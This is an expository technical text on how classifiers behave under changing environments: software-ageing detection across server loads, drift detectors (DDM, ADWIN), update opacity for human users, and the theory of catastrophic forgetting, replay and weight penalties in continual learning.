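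The threshold with the fewest errors depends on the mix of traffic. If heavy load makes up a share h of the readings, a threshold of 40 misclassifies h/2 of all readings and a threshold of 70 misclassifies (1 − h)/2. Every other threshold does worse than the better of these two, so the best threshold is 40 while h is below one half and jumps to 70 when h passes one half. If heavy load grows from 49 to 51 per cent of traffic and the engineers move the threshold accordingly, the error rate under light load rises from zero to 50 per cent. The average error rate is 24.5 per cent before and after, so a team that watches only the average would not notice the change.

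The conflict comes from readings such as 55, which indicate ageing under light load and health under heavy load. Lin and colleagues describe this generally with the function m_e(x) = E_e[Y | X = x], the average outcome in environment e among cases with recorded input x. No prediction from x has a lower average squared error in that environment. If ageing is coded as 1 and health as 0, m_e(55) is 1 under light load and 0 under heavy load. Correcting for the fault rate, as a hospital might correct for its pneumonia rate, would change nothing here because the rate is one half under both loads.

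A more flexible classifier would only partly help. Trained on both loads, it could learn that readings of 40 to 50 mean ageing and readings of 60 to 70 mean health. But a quarter of all readings fall between 50 and 60, where ageing and health are equally likely, so its error rate can't go below 12.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues note that a more expressive model cannot recover information that was not recorded.

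The extra thresholds can also cause errors under other loads. Suppose that under a medium load, healthy servers are at 35–55 and ageing ones at 55–75. The flexible rule would be wrong on 62.5 per cent of these readings, whereas the threshold of 55 would make no errors. These ranges suit the simple rule exactly, but they illustrate Lin and colleagues' main argument that complex rules fitted to one set of environments can transfer worse than a straight line.

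Recording the load resolves the conflict. Let L be 0 under light load and 1 under heavy load. The score

memory use − 40 − 30L

is zero at 40 under light load and at 70 under heavy load, so a linear classifier with L as a second input makes no errors. One number is enough because the load only shifts the threshold. If three loads coded as 0, 1 and 2 had thresholds of 40, 70 and 75, a linear model would need a separate yes-or-no input for each load. If high memory use meant ageing under one load and health under another, it would also need the product of load and memory use.

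### A frozen detector on a real database server

Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, tested a frozen detector on recordings from an earlier experiment. The recordings tracked the memory use of Microsoft's SQL Server database every five seconds over 48 hours, under low, medium and high request rates.

Nobody had labelled the recordings, so the team wrote a rule to label them. They labelled the first ten minutes as normal because a server's memory use is unstable while it starts up. For the rest, they separated the long-term trend from repeating patterns and noise, then fitted straight lines to the trend in sliding windows. If the slope exceeded 0.5 memory units per reading, they labelled the window as ageing. The label depends on how fast memory use is growing, not on its level. The paper mentions no classifier input other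 than memory use, and doesn't specify whether this input included recent growth or only the current level.

The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each split the inputs at thresholds and then vote. The team trained it only on the low-load recording. Random forests are trained without gradient descent, so the study is evidence about how a fixed boundary performs under a new load, but not about how gradient steps place one. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

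| Load | Accuracy | Ageing readings flagged | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.95% | 99.96% | about 0.1% |
| Medium | 65.4% | 77.5% | 69% |
| High | 73.6% | 84.0% | 53% |

Under medium load, the forest flagged normal readings almost as often as ageing ones, so an alarm was little evidence of ageing. The low-load result comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Readings taken five seconds apart are nearly identical, so if the folds mixed neighbouring readings, the low-load test was too easy, and part of the drop in performance is due to that rather than to the change of load.

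Moura and colleagues then combined pieces of the recordings into four artificial streams. Two switch suddenly, one from low to medium load and the other from low to high. In the third, readings from a different load are mixed in gradually, and in the fourth the loads alternate. The team compared the frozen forest with two versions that retrain when a drift detector (a statistical test for a change in the error rate) raises an alarm. One version uses a detector called DDM and the other uses ADWIN.

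The study's main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of ageing readings detected). Going by the published figures, 72 to 81 per cent of the readings in each stream count as ageing, so even a program that labels every reading "ageing" gets a high F1 score. The first column of scores gives this baseline, which was calculated for this report and is not in the study.

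| Stream | Always "ageing" | Frozen | Updated, DDM | Updated, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, low to medium | 0.849 | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.989 |
| Sudden, low to high | 0.838 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.938 |
| Gradual | 0.892 | 0.853 | 0.930 | 0.978 |
| Recurring | 0.880 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.984 |

The frozen forest beat the baseline on only one stream. The forest updated with DDM beat the baseline on two, but did worse than the frozen forest in both sudden shifts. The forest updated with ADWIN was well ahead on every stream.

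The frozen forest's accuracy on the recurring stream was 58.1 per cent, lower than on any of the three full recordings. Moura and colleagues attribute this to the frequent alternation, but if the forest classifies each reading on its own, the order of the readings can't affect its accuracy. The pieces chosen for the stream were probably harder than average.

### How a drift detector decides

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed DDM in 2004. After i readings with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is

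s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. A new model then learns only from the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

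Suppose a classifier has misclassified 2 per cent of 1,000 readings, and a change in load then makes half of its answers wrong. DDM would typically declare drift after about 18 more readings. After 100,000 readings at the same 2 per cent error rate, it would need about 180, because the longer record dilutes the new errors. At one reading every five seconds, the delay grows from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

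Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which the correct labels changed after every 1,000 examples. In one test the two classes swapped, so the old and new boundaries conflicted completely. DDM reduced a neural network's final error rate from 48.9 per cent, close to chance, to 1.9 per cent. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, improved only from 12.6 to 11.5 per cent. On records from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree had to predict whether prices in the final week would be above or below their recent average. Its error rate was 23.5 per cent when it was trained on all earlier data and 19.9 per cent when DDM chose the training period. The best period the researchers could find by checking against the test answers gave 19.0 per cent.

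Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and drops the older part if the two differ by more than chance would explain. This limits the dilution that slows DDM. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

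Some delay in detection is unavoidable, and it is longest for small changes. A test that requires a difference of three standard deviations needs roughly 700 new readings to show that an error rate has risen from 20 to 25 per cent, which takes about an hour at one reading every five seconds.

### Why DDM failed on sudden shifts

After an alarm from either detector, Moura and colleagues retrained the forest on the latest 2,000 readings, which cover almost three hours. If DDM raises its alarm 18 readings after a sudden switch, more than 99 per cent of those readings still come from the old load. Gama and colleagues' proposed rule would have used only the readings since the warning, which in this example would be about ten readings, all from the new load.

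Moura and colleagues also suspect that DDM retrained on mixed data. DDM's formula suggests that it may also fail to replace a poor model. After each alarm, the detector resets and takes the retrained model's error rate as normal. If that rate is high from the start, it has no low point to rise from, so DDM may not raise another alarm. ADWIN responds to any significant difference between older and newer results, including an improvement, so it has more chances to retrain.

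The paper credits ADWIN's success to its window, which discards outdated readings. But the team describes retraining both versions on the same fixed number of readings, so ADWIN's window could affect only when and how often retraining happened, neither of which the paper reports.

Both detectors also need the correct label for every reading soon after it arrives. The team computed its labels from the trend of a complete recording, including later readings, so on a live server the labels would come late. If an operator could compute them immediately, there would be hardly any need for the classifier. Because labels based on windows come in long runs, a rule that repeats the last known label might also score well, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

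### Delays and false alarms when loads alternate

In the two-load example, suppose an updated model needs 100 readings after each switch to detect the change and learn the right threshold, and half of its answers are wrong until then. If the load changes every 1,000 readings, its error rate is 5 per cent. If the load changes every 200 readings, the error rate is 25 per cent, the same as with the best frozen threshold. If the load changes more often than that, the updated model does worse than the frozen one. At one change every 100 readings, the model finishes learning each threshold just as the load changes again.

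A detector set to respond faster will raise more false alarms. DDM is especially prone to them when the classifier is very accurate. If there have been no errors yet, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the first error crosses the warning and drift levels at once. A false alarm can do harm because it makes the model retrain on the latest 2,000 readings. If those all come from light load, the new model has no examples of heavy load and will do badly when heavy load returns.

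### Load as an input, separate models or retraining

Server operators can usually measure the request rate directly, so they do not have to infer the load from its effects. The study did not test a forest trained on all three loads with the request rate as an input. Such a test would show how much of ADWIN's advantage a frozen model could match.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
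| One model with the load as an input | The load at every reading; labelled examples from every load | The load is measured wrongly, or a new kind of load appears |
| One model per load, with a switch | The same, and enough examples to train each model separately | The switch selects the wrong model |
| Retraining after an alarm | Fresh labels and a stable period after each change | Labels arrive late, or loads alternate quickly |

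A single model with load as an input can use the patterns common to all loads. Separate models can differ in every respect, but each has less data to learn from. Both approaches require operators to have recorded the condition that matters. Moura and colleagues point out that real workloads also vary in the mix and complexity of queries. If a complex query uses more memory than a simple one, two servers with the same request rate could still need different thresholds. Retraining doesn't require anyone to identify the cause of a change, so it is more useful when nobody anticipated the change.

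In the two-load example, the wrong model gives a wrong answer half the time, so a switch that picks the wrong model in 10 per cent of cases causes an overall error rate of 5 per cent. If the switch were wrong more than a quarter of the time, the flexible classifier that ignores load would be more accurate. A numerical load input allows smaller mistakes. If the load is measured as 0.1 instead of 0, the threshold moves by 3 points and the error rate is 7.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when one load is mistaken for the other.

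The light-load model causes false alarms and needless restarts on a busy server, while the heavy-load model misses every fault on a quiet one. Suppose a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a needless restart. If the load is uncertain, the light-load model has the lower expected harm unless the probability of heavy load exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

### When users can't follow the updates

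An operator who works with a detector for months learns when to trust it, but an update can make that experience misleading. If retraining moves the threshold from 40 to 70 per cent, a quiet server at 55 per cent no longer triggers the alarm it did before. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why an updated model gives a different answer from the old version for the same input. He argues that this slows users' adjustment to the new version and leaves them to decide which version was right.

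Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used an online game to measure the effect of updates. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer without the program earned nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so players had to learn where the program failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of 150 rounds, some players received a version that was right 85 per cent of the time but failed on different objects. They did worse than players whose program was never updated, because they had to learn where the new version failed. An update that introduced no new errors improved results.

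The game shows that a more accurate program can make its users less successful, at least for a while. Its objects had random labels, so that no player could become an expert. Doctors or engineers with knowledge of their own might notice new errors sooner.

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the two-load example, moving the threshold from 40 to 70 leaves average accuracy at 75 per cent, but compatibility is only two thirds. Adding the load as an input instead raises both accuracy and compatibility to 100 per cent. The answer for a given memory reading still varies with the load, but operators can learn the fixed rule it follows.

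In tests on data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200. Performance rose every time, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. They then added a penalty for errors on examples that the old model had classified correctly. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a strong one reduced performance more. The penalty in effect gives those examples extra weight, so its effect may fade in a network that fits all its training data, as the effect of importance weights did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

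One objection to Hatherley's argument is that it holds machines to a double standard, since human experts and medical guidelines also change without much explanation. He replies that unexplained changes cause trouble there too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors were confused by frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and usually affects fewer decisions than a widely used program. Another objection is that users need no explanation if tests show that the new version is more accurate. Hatherley answers that the program should be judged by how well people and program perform together, which can get worse when the program improves, as it did in the game.

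*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes a technical remedy: estimate how much each input contributed to the old and new versions' answers, and report the difference. Hatherley sees promise in explanations that compare two versions, but warns that they only approximate a model's reasoning and can add to users' workload. He suggests that simple, interpretable models may often be the best choice until better remedies exist. If a detector has one threshold, a notice that it has moved from 40 to 70 fully explains the update, but a retrained forest's changes can't be described so briefly.

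*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes announcing only updates that change a system's behaviour enough to matter, because announcing every update would overwhelm users and stopping all updates would let the model deteriorate as conditions change. The provider records measurements such as accuracy and robustness at deployment and repeats them after each update. If the new measurements, taken together, differ from the originals by more than a set limit, users receive a notice suited to their role. In an invented example, retraining slightly improves a stroke-triage system overall but makes it recommend transfers more often for some elderly patients. Doctors see a short banner about the change, and auditors get a full record.

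Whether the rule requires a notice depends on which measurements are on the list. Moving the server threshold from 40 to 70 does not change the average error rate, so no notice would be required if the list had only that figure. If the list includes the error rate under each load, both figures change by 50 percentage points. Because the rule compares updates with the original version, it would also require no notice if a later update moved the threshold back to 40, although operators may by then have become used to 70.

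## Training on two environments in turn

An updated model usually learns from one environment at a time. While a server is busy, no light-load readings arrive to keep the boundary accurate for light load. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, reports what can happen under this kind of training. They trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems with the number one, such as 1 + 4, until it answered all of them correctly, and then switched to 17 problems with the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones. It even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 badly wrong, although both problems were in both sets. In a second experiment, with lists of paired items, they varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate and gave the network extra practice on the first list, but none of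 these changes reduced the forgetting enough. A network trained on both lists together learned them easily. McCloskey and Cohen called this loss of earlier learning catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

### Defining forgetting

In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) study the simplest form of this training, which they call sequential gradient descent. The model takes K gradient steps on the loss of one environment, then K steps on the loss of the next, carrying over only the weights. Each block of K steps is a stage, and a cycle is one stage in every environment.

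Let L_A be the loss summed over the examples in environment A. If the weights are w_A at the end of a stage in A and w_B after a later stage in B, then

forgetting of A = L_A(w_B) − L_A(w_A).

This number can be positive even when every answer in A is still correct, because the loss also rises when correct answers become less confident. It can be negative if training on B helps with A. For a whole cycle, Jung and colleagues measure the forgetting in each environment at the end of the cycle and average it over all environments.

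### Six points in two environments

One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. All six examples have the label +1:

| Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| (1.1, 1.8) | (1.1, −1.8) |
| (1.2, 1.9) | (1.2, −1.9) |

The maximum-margin direction for A alone is (1.1, 1.8), and a classifier with those weights misclassifies every point in B. For all six points together, the direction is (1, 0), with (1, 2) and (1, −2) as support vectors.

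Because all the labels are +1, a step on an example in B lowers the margin of an example in A whenever their inner product is negative. The inner product is 1 − 4 = −3 for (1, 2) and (1, −2), and it lies between −2.6 and −2.03 for the other eight pairs. Every step in one environment therefore lowers every margin in the other.

Even so, the model can learn both. Starting from zero weights, with ten steps per stage and a step size of 0.1, the update rule gives these results:

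| After a stage in | Weights | Angle from (1, 0) | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.61, 1.05) | 60° | 0.20 | 4.69 |
| B | (1.49, −0.48) | −18° | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| A | (1.95, 0.33) | 10° | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| B | (2.27, −0.23) | −6° | 0.37 | 0.16 |

After the first stage, the classifier gets all of B wrong. The second stage corrects that and raises the loss on A by nearly 1, although the classifier still gets all of A right. In the second cycle, the loss on A rises by less than 0.2. Training on the two environments moves the second weight in opposite directions, but both increase the first weight. As the first weight grows, each swing in the second turns the boundary through a smaller angle.

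Forgetting depends on how the examples are grouped as well as on the examples themselves. Jung and colleagues also divided the same six points so that examples in different environments mostly pointed the same way. Forgetting per cycle was then always negative, meaning that training on each environment improved performance on the other, and it rose toward zero as the losses became small.

### Training each environment to convergence

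Engineers could also train on each environment until the loss stops falling. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) analyze a version of this with a small penalty on changing the weights. Each stage minimizes the loss on the current environment plus λ/2 times the squared distance from the previous stage's weights. They use the exponential loss, e^(−m) for a margin of m, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins.

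As λ approaches zero, the weight vector becomes very long, but its direction approaches that of the vector produced by a geometric procedure, which we can call sequential margin projections. The procedure starts at w = 0. At each stage, it moves w the shortest distance to a point where every example in the current environment has a margin of at least 1. If they all already do, w stays where it is.

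For the six points, the first stage gives weights of (0.25, 0.40), the maximum-margin solution for A. The margins in B are then between −0.56 and −0.46. The lowest belongs to (1, −2), which needs 1.56 more to reach a margin of 1. The squared length of that example is 5, so the smallest sufficient change to the weights is to add 1.56/5, or 0.31, times (1, −2). The new weights are about (0.56, −0.22), which happen to meet the margin requirement for the other two examples in B. All the examples in A are still classified correctly, but their smallest margin has dropped from 1 to 0.12.

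Evron and colleagues measure forgetting by the square of the shortfall, which is how far the worst example's margin falls below 1. Here the shortfall is 0.88 and forgetting is 0.78. Each further cycle reduces the shortfall by 64 per cent, so the smallest margin in A is 0.68 after the second stage in B and 0.89 after the third. As the cycles repeat, the weights approach (1, 0).

If some linear classifier gives every example in every environment a margin of at least 1, a projection never moves w farther from the set of such joint solutions. Evron and colleagues prove that this distance shrinks exponentially when the environments repeat in a fixed cycle. They also prove that the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest joint solution, so the gap between the boundary and the nearest example is at least half the best possible gap.

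The procedure can stop before it reaches the largest margin. Jung and colleagues give an example with three features, where one environment contains (1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 1) and the other contains (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2), all labeled positive. The joint maximum-margin solution is (1, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from the nearest example. The projections end at (12/11, 1/11, 1/11), where that distance is 0.91. These weights already satisfy the constraints from both environments, so neither stage changes them.

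Jung and colleagues also doubt that the scheme describes ordinary training. Each stage has to run to convergence, which takes longer as λ shrinks, whereas engineers usually train for a fixed number of steps.

### Many cycles of plain gradient descent

If some linear classifier gets every example in every environment right, training can reach a joint solution without a penalty. Jung and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of sufficiently small steps per stage, sequential gradient descent brings the loss on all environments to zero, and its weights turn toward the direction that maximizes the margin over all the environments together. This holds when the environments recur in a fixed cycle and, with probability 1, when each stage picks one at random. Gradient descent on a single environment would instead tend to that environment's own maximum-margin boundary.

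As on a single dataset, the boundary's direction settles slowly, with an error that falls only like 1/ln t after t stages. (The proof assumes that every support vector has a nonzero coefficient in the joint maximum-margin solution, which is true of almost all datasets.)

Forgetting fades much faster. If there are M environments, the average forgetting in cycle J is at most

ηK × L(J)² × N/M.

Here η is the step size, and L(J) is a bound on the joint loss that falls like (ln J)²/J. N is the sum of the absolute values of all negative inner products between examples in different environments, after each example is multiplied by its label. The sum counts each ordered pair of environments. The bound on forgetting therefore falls like (ln J)⁴/J². For the six points, N/M is 21.6. Positive inner products give a matching limit on how far forgetting can go below zero. The six points have no positive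 inner products between environments, so forgetting is not negative in any cycle.

The loss appears squared because forgetting depends on how well the model fits both environments. A step on example j in B changes the margin of example i in A by η s(−m_j) times their inner product, where m_j is the margin of example j. The loss on A changes with the margin of example i at the rate s(−m_i). Forgetting is therefore proportional to s(−m_i) s(−m_j), and each factor is smaller than the loss on its example. Once the model fits both environments well, the steps on B are tiny and A's loss is barely sensitive to the margin changes they cause.

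In a test with three artificial environments, Jung and colleagues ran 300 stages of 1,000 steps each, and the weights turned toward the joint direction as predicted. The same happened when they drew new examples at every stage, so the result doesn't seem to depend on repeating the same examples.

### Small steps and few cycles

The theorem requires very small steps. For the six points, with ten steps per stage in a fixed cycle, the step size must be below about 0.0003 to meet its condition. A whole stage starting from zero weights would then move w by only about 0.01. The limit is inversely proportional to K, the number of steps per stage, so even a long stage can't move the model far. Training under this condition resembles training on all environments at once, which makes the result less surprising.

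Two facts weaken this objection. The calculation above used a step size of 0.1, more than 300 times the limit, and forgetting still shrank from the first cycle to the second. For random order, the theorem's limit does not depend on the length of the stages, and it is about 0.017 for the six points. But Jung and colleagues prove only eventual convergence in that case, without a rate for the loss or for forgetting.

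The guarantee is also of little use for the first few cycles, because the factor (ln J)⁴/J² increases until about the seventh cycle before it begins to fall. It is about 0.045 by cycle 100 and about 0.002 by cycle 1,000. A computer can simulate a thousand cycles within seconds, but a model that follows the seasons would need a thousand years to complete them.

The joint loss also does not fall steadily within a cycle. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, four environments each have one example near (1, 2), and a fifth has only (1, −2). Even at a step size of one millionth, the joint loss rises during every stage in the fifth environment, though it falls during the other stages and over whole cycles. A model tested at the end of a stage in the fifth environment would be worse than before that stage, and the theorem does not protect users who need the model then.

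### When no straight boundary fits every environment

In some environments, the same input has opposite labels, as a memory reading of 55 per cent does under the two server loads. Suppose a model has a single weight w and receives only this reading, coded as x = 1. Under light load the label is always +1 (ageing), and under heavy load it is always −1 (healthy). With equal numbers of examples from each load, the joint loss is lowest at w = 0, where the model gives each label a probability of 50 per cent.

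Sequential gradient descent with a constant step size never settles there. With stages of 100 steps and a step size of 0.01, w eventually alternates between about 0.25 and −0.25, so the predicted probability of ageing alternates between 56 and 44 per cent. With stages of 1,000 steps, w alternates between 1.86 and −1.86, and the probability between 87 and 13 per cent. The forgetting in each cycle stays at 0.25 in the first case and 1.86 in the second, however long training continues.

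Jung and colleagues prove that training converges to the joint minimum in such cases if the environments recur in a fixed cycle and the step size shrinks as the planned number of cycles grows. For J cycles, the step size must be roughly proportional to (ln J)/(JK). The squared distance from the joint minimum then falls like (ln J)²/J². In the one-weight example, a smaller step size helps because, for short stages, w swings to either side by about ηK/4, which is proportional to the step size.

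This condition is awkward for a model in use because someone has to decide the number of cycles in advance, and a model with tiny steps learns slowly if a new environment appears. The theorem also covers only a fixed cycle, not random order.

Jung and colleagues tested the result with a linear classifier that distinguished airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, divided into three sets of 512. They ran 1,350 cycles with 50 steps per stage and a constant step size of 0.01, which was larger than the theorem allows. The weights came close to those of a jointly trained classifier but did not match them. The difference is hard to interpret because the jointly trained classifier was still improving after 200,000 steps. All three sets contained the same two kinds of object, so they probably conflicted much less than the two server loads do.

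Converging to the joint minimum may not be desirable. In the full two-load example, the joint minimum is the compromise threshold of 55. A model that forgets each load while it learns the other does better than this compromise if the loads change rarely enough. Forgetting is clearly harmful only if one set of weights could have worked well in both environments.

### One pass through many environments

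If the environments do not recur, training may miss a joint solution even when one exists. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence of environments with one example each. The examples have length 1 and lie around a circle slightly above a horizontal plane, so a vertical weight vector of length 10 gives all of them a margin of 1. Each example differs only slightly from the one before, so each projection changes the weights only slightly. These changes mostly turn the weights sideways, following the sequence, and add little to their vertical component. Examples elsewhere on the circle end up badly misclassified. In the team's calculations, the worst forgetting did not fade as they divided the circle among more environments, and it came close to the maximum their theory allows.

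Gradual change is therefore not necessarily easier than abrupt change. But the order of the environments makes a big difference. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, prove that for sequential margin projections in random order, the expected average forgetting after k stages is at most

7C / k^(1/4),

where C is the squared length of the shortest joint solution times the squared length of the longest example. This is true even if every environment occurs only once, so shuffling alone can prevent lasting forgetting in a long enough sequence. For the circle, C is 100.

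The proof treats each projection as one step of stochastic gradient descent. Let f be half the squared distance from w to the set of weights that satisfy an environment. The gradient of f points from the nearest weights in that set to w, so a gradient descent step of size 1 moves w exactly onto them. That step size is too large for most standard results about the final weights of a run, so the team had to prove a new result.

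Their earlier bound for random order, from 2023, falls exponentially, like e^(−k/(4TC)) for T recurring environments. It eventually becomes much smaller than the new bound, but it is almost useless early on if T and C are large. With 1,000 environments and C = 100, it has fallen by only 22 per cent after 100,000 stages. The new bound is then 0.39C, about half the old one, and does not depend on the number of environments.

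The new guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. The 2023 paper already showed that forgetting can never exceed C, and the new bound drops below C only after 2,401 stages. Reducing the bound tenfold requires 10,000 times as many stages. The true rate may be better, and Evron and colleagues suspect that theirs can be improved. In the related problem of predicting numbers instead of classes, the best known lower limit on worst-case forgetting is proportional to 1/k.

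They also warn that many tests of continual learning shuffle their tasks, which by itself reduces forgetting. Some of a method's apparent success at preventing forgetting can therefore come from the random order. Real environments often change gradually, which may be a harder test.

### A four-parameter model that never learns both

All these guarantees depend on the score being linear. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo et al., 2026) extends the projection result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. Training on each environment to convergence with a vanishing penalty again moves the parameters to the nearest point that gives every example in the environment a margin of at least 1. But the set of such points can curve inward or consist of separate pieces, so a projection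 may move the parameters away from the joint solutions.

Their counterexample has two features, four parameters and the score

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

Each environment has one positive example, close to (1/9, 1) in A and (1/9, −1) in B. The actual coordinates differ from these by less than 0.01, which the figures below ignore. The second feature has opposite signs in the two environments, so a solution that works for both has to rely on the first. This requires u₁² − v₁² to be at least about 9, so u₁ must be at least about 3.

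Training starts with all four parameters at zero. The nearest point that satisfies A has u₂ = 1, at a distance of 1. Using the first feature instead would require u₁ = 3, which is three times as far away. In the next stage, B requires v₂² − u₂² to be 1, and the nearest such point has u₂ = 0.5 and v₂ of about 1.12. The score of A's example is now −1, so the model gets it wrong. When A returns, training adjusts u₂ and v₂ again, and then B's example has a score of −1. This cycle repeats forever. In any single stage, changing u₂ and v₂ takes a smaller move than raising u₁, so u₁ stays at zero.

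A linear classifier trained on the same two examples does learn both, but slowly. Each projection, in either environment, adds a little to its first weight, and these additions accumulate. After the first stage, it takes 28 more before the classifier gets both examples right. The four-parameter model therefore fails because of how its parameters produce the boundary, not because of the data. The two models can represent exactly the same straight boundaries and differ only in how their parameters produce them.

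Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure occurs for a whole range of similar datasets and in any order of the two environments. For any limited region of starting points, they can also adjust the data to produce a similar failure. Their result concerns training to convergence with a vanishing penalty, so it doesn't settle whether plain gradient descent in short stages would fail too. With gradient descent, the step in u₁ is proportional to u₁ and has the same sign in both environments. From a small positive start, u₁ would grow at every step, so short stages might well find the joint solution.

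Schliserman and colleagues also show that if training starts close enough to a joint solution and the score is a smooth function of the parameters, the projections converge to the set of joint solutions at an exponential rate. This holds when the environments repeat in a fixed cycle, and on average when their order is random. The required closeness depends on the joint solution, so nobody can check it without knowing roughly where that solution lies. The smoothness condition excludes ordinary ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks. The guaranteed rate also tends to get worse with depth, because the score of a deep network can be very sensitive to small changes in its parameters. Schliserman and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that deeper networks forget more.

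Jung and colleagues had a more encouraging result with an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 units. They trained it on three artificial environments that only a bent boundary could separate. They chose stages of 3,000 steps so that the network would learn each environment thoroughly rather than drift toward a compromise. Forgetting was large in the first few cycles and then fell to nearly zero. The final boundary was almost the same as that of a network trained on all three environments together. The network was wide and had two input features, so it could fit the data in many ways. The result shows that repetition can work beyond linear models, but not how often it works in deep networks.

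### Replay

During a stage in B, training follows the gradient of L_B alone, whereas joint training would follow the gradient of L_A + L_B. Most remedies for forgetting can be seen as ways of adding back an estimate of the missing L_A gradient.

Replay does so directly by saving some examples from A and mixing them into the batches during B. If the saved examples are a random sample, weighted to represent all of A, their gradient equals the missing one on average, at least at first. If only a few are saved, a large network may memorize them, as the networks trained on Waterbirds memorized the rare images. The losses on the saved examples then fall to almost zero, and replaying them no longer protects the network's accuracy on the rest of A.

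A linear classifier can need very few saved examples from an earlier environment. In the six-point problem, saving (1, 2) is enough, because that point and all of B give the same maximum-margin boundary as joint training. But nobody could know this while training on A, where (1, 2) is not a support vector. A sensible choice at that stage would be to save A's only support vector, (1.1, 1.8). Training on that point and B gives weights of (0.95, −0.025), which are only 1.5 degrees from the joint direction and still classify all of A correctly. Saving (1.1, 1.8) works nearly as well here because A's examples are close together. In general, which examples are worth saving depends on later environments.

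Replay needs storage and adds computation to every later stage of training, since the model has to process old examples along with new ones. It may also be illegal or impractical. A hospital may have to delete patients' X-rays after a certain time, or may not be allowed to send them to the company that updates the model. To avoid keeping the originals, some researchers train a second model to generate artificial examples of the old data, but that model must also learn from one environment after another without forgetting.

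### Penalties on changing the parameters

A penalty replaces the missing gradient with a pull toward the old weights. The simplest version adds to the loss λ/2 times the squared distance between w and w_A, which contributes λ(w − w_A) to the gradient. It requires a copy of the old weights but no old examples. The penalty also resists useful changes, so a very large λ keeps the model at A's boundary and prevents it from learning B. If λ is very small, the result is sequential margin projections, with all the forgetting described above.

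Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to resist only the harmful changes. It penalizes changes to each parameter in proportion to how much the old answers depend on that parameter, usually measured by the Fisher information. For a logistic classifier, the Fisher information for a weight is the sum of s(m) s(−m) x² over the old examples, where m is an example's margin and x is the feature that the weight multiplies. Including the corresponding terms for products of different features gives the full curvature of the old loss at w_A.

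This approximation is accurate near w_A but can be far too weak for larger changes. The penalty protects A less the better the model fitted A, because s(m) s(−m) shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 6, it is only about 0.0025. If training on B pushes an example from that margin to −6, its loss rises by about 6, but the penalty for this change is about 0.18 at its natural strength.

Evron and colleagues found another problem, which remains even when the penalty uses the full Fisher information. Such a penalty prevents forgetting completely when a linear model fits numbers and some set of weights fits all environments, but it does not in classification. In their example, the first environment has two positive examples at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The projection gives weights of (1, 1), and because the two examples are symmetrical, the penalty is the same in every direction.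 The next environment has one positive example at (1, −1), which these weights give a score of zero. The nearest weights that give it a margin of 1 are (1.5, 0.5), which reduce the margin of (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5. The weights (2, 1) would have given all three examples a margin of at least 1.

The penalty favors (1.5, 0.5) because it penalizes increases and decreases in the old scores alike. This is right for a model that predicts numbers, since moving a correct prediction in either direction makes it wrong. For a classifier, raising the score of a positive example does no harm. At (2, 1), the margin of (1, 0) has doubled, and the penalty increases even though this change is an improvement.

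The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to stay fairly steady. Evron and colleagues show that if λ is squared at each stage, as in 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, training that alternates between two environments may never reach a joint solution, even when it would with a constant λ. The length of the weights is roughly proportional to ln(1/λ), which doubles at each stage, so the weights from the previous stage count for only half as much as they would with a constant λ. Milder schedules, such as halving λ at each stage, make no difference in the limit of weak penalties.

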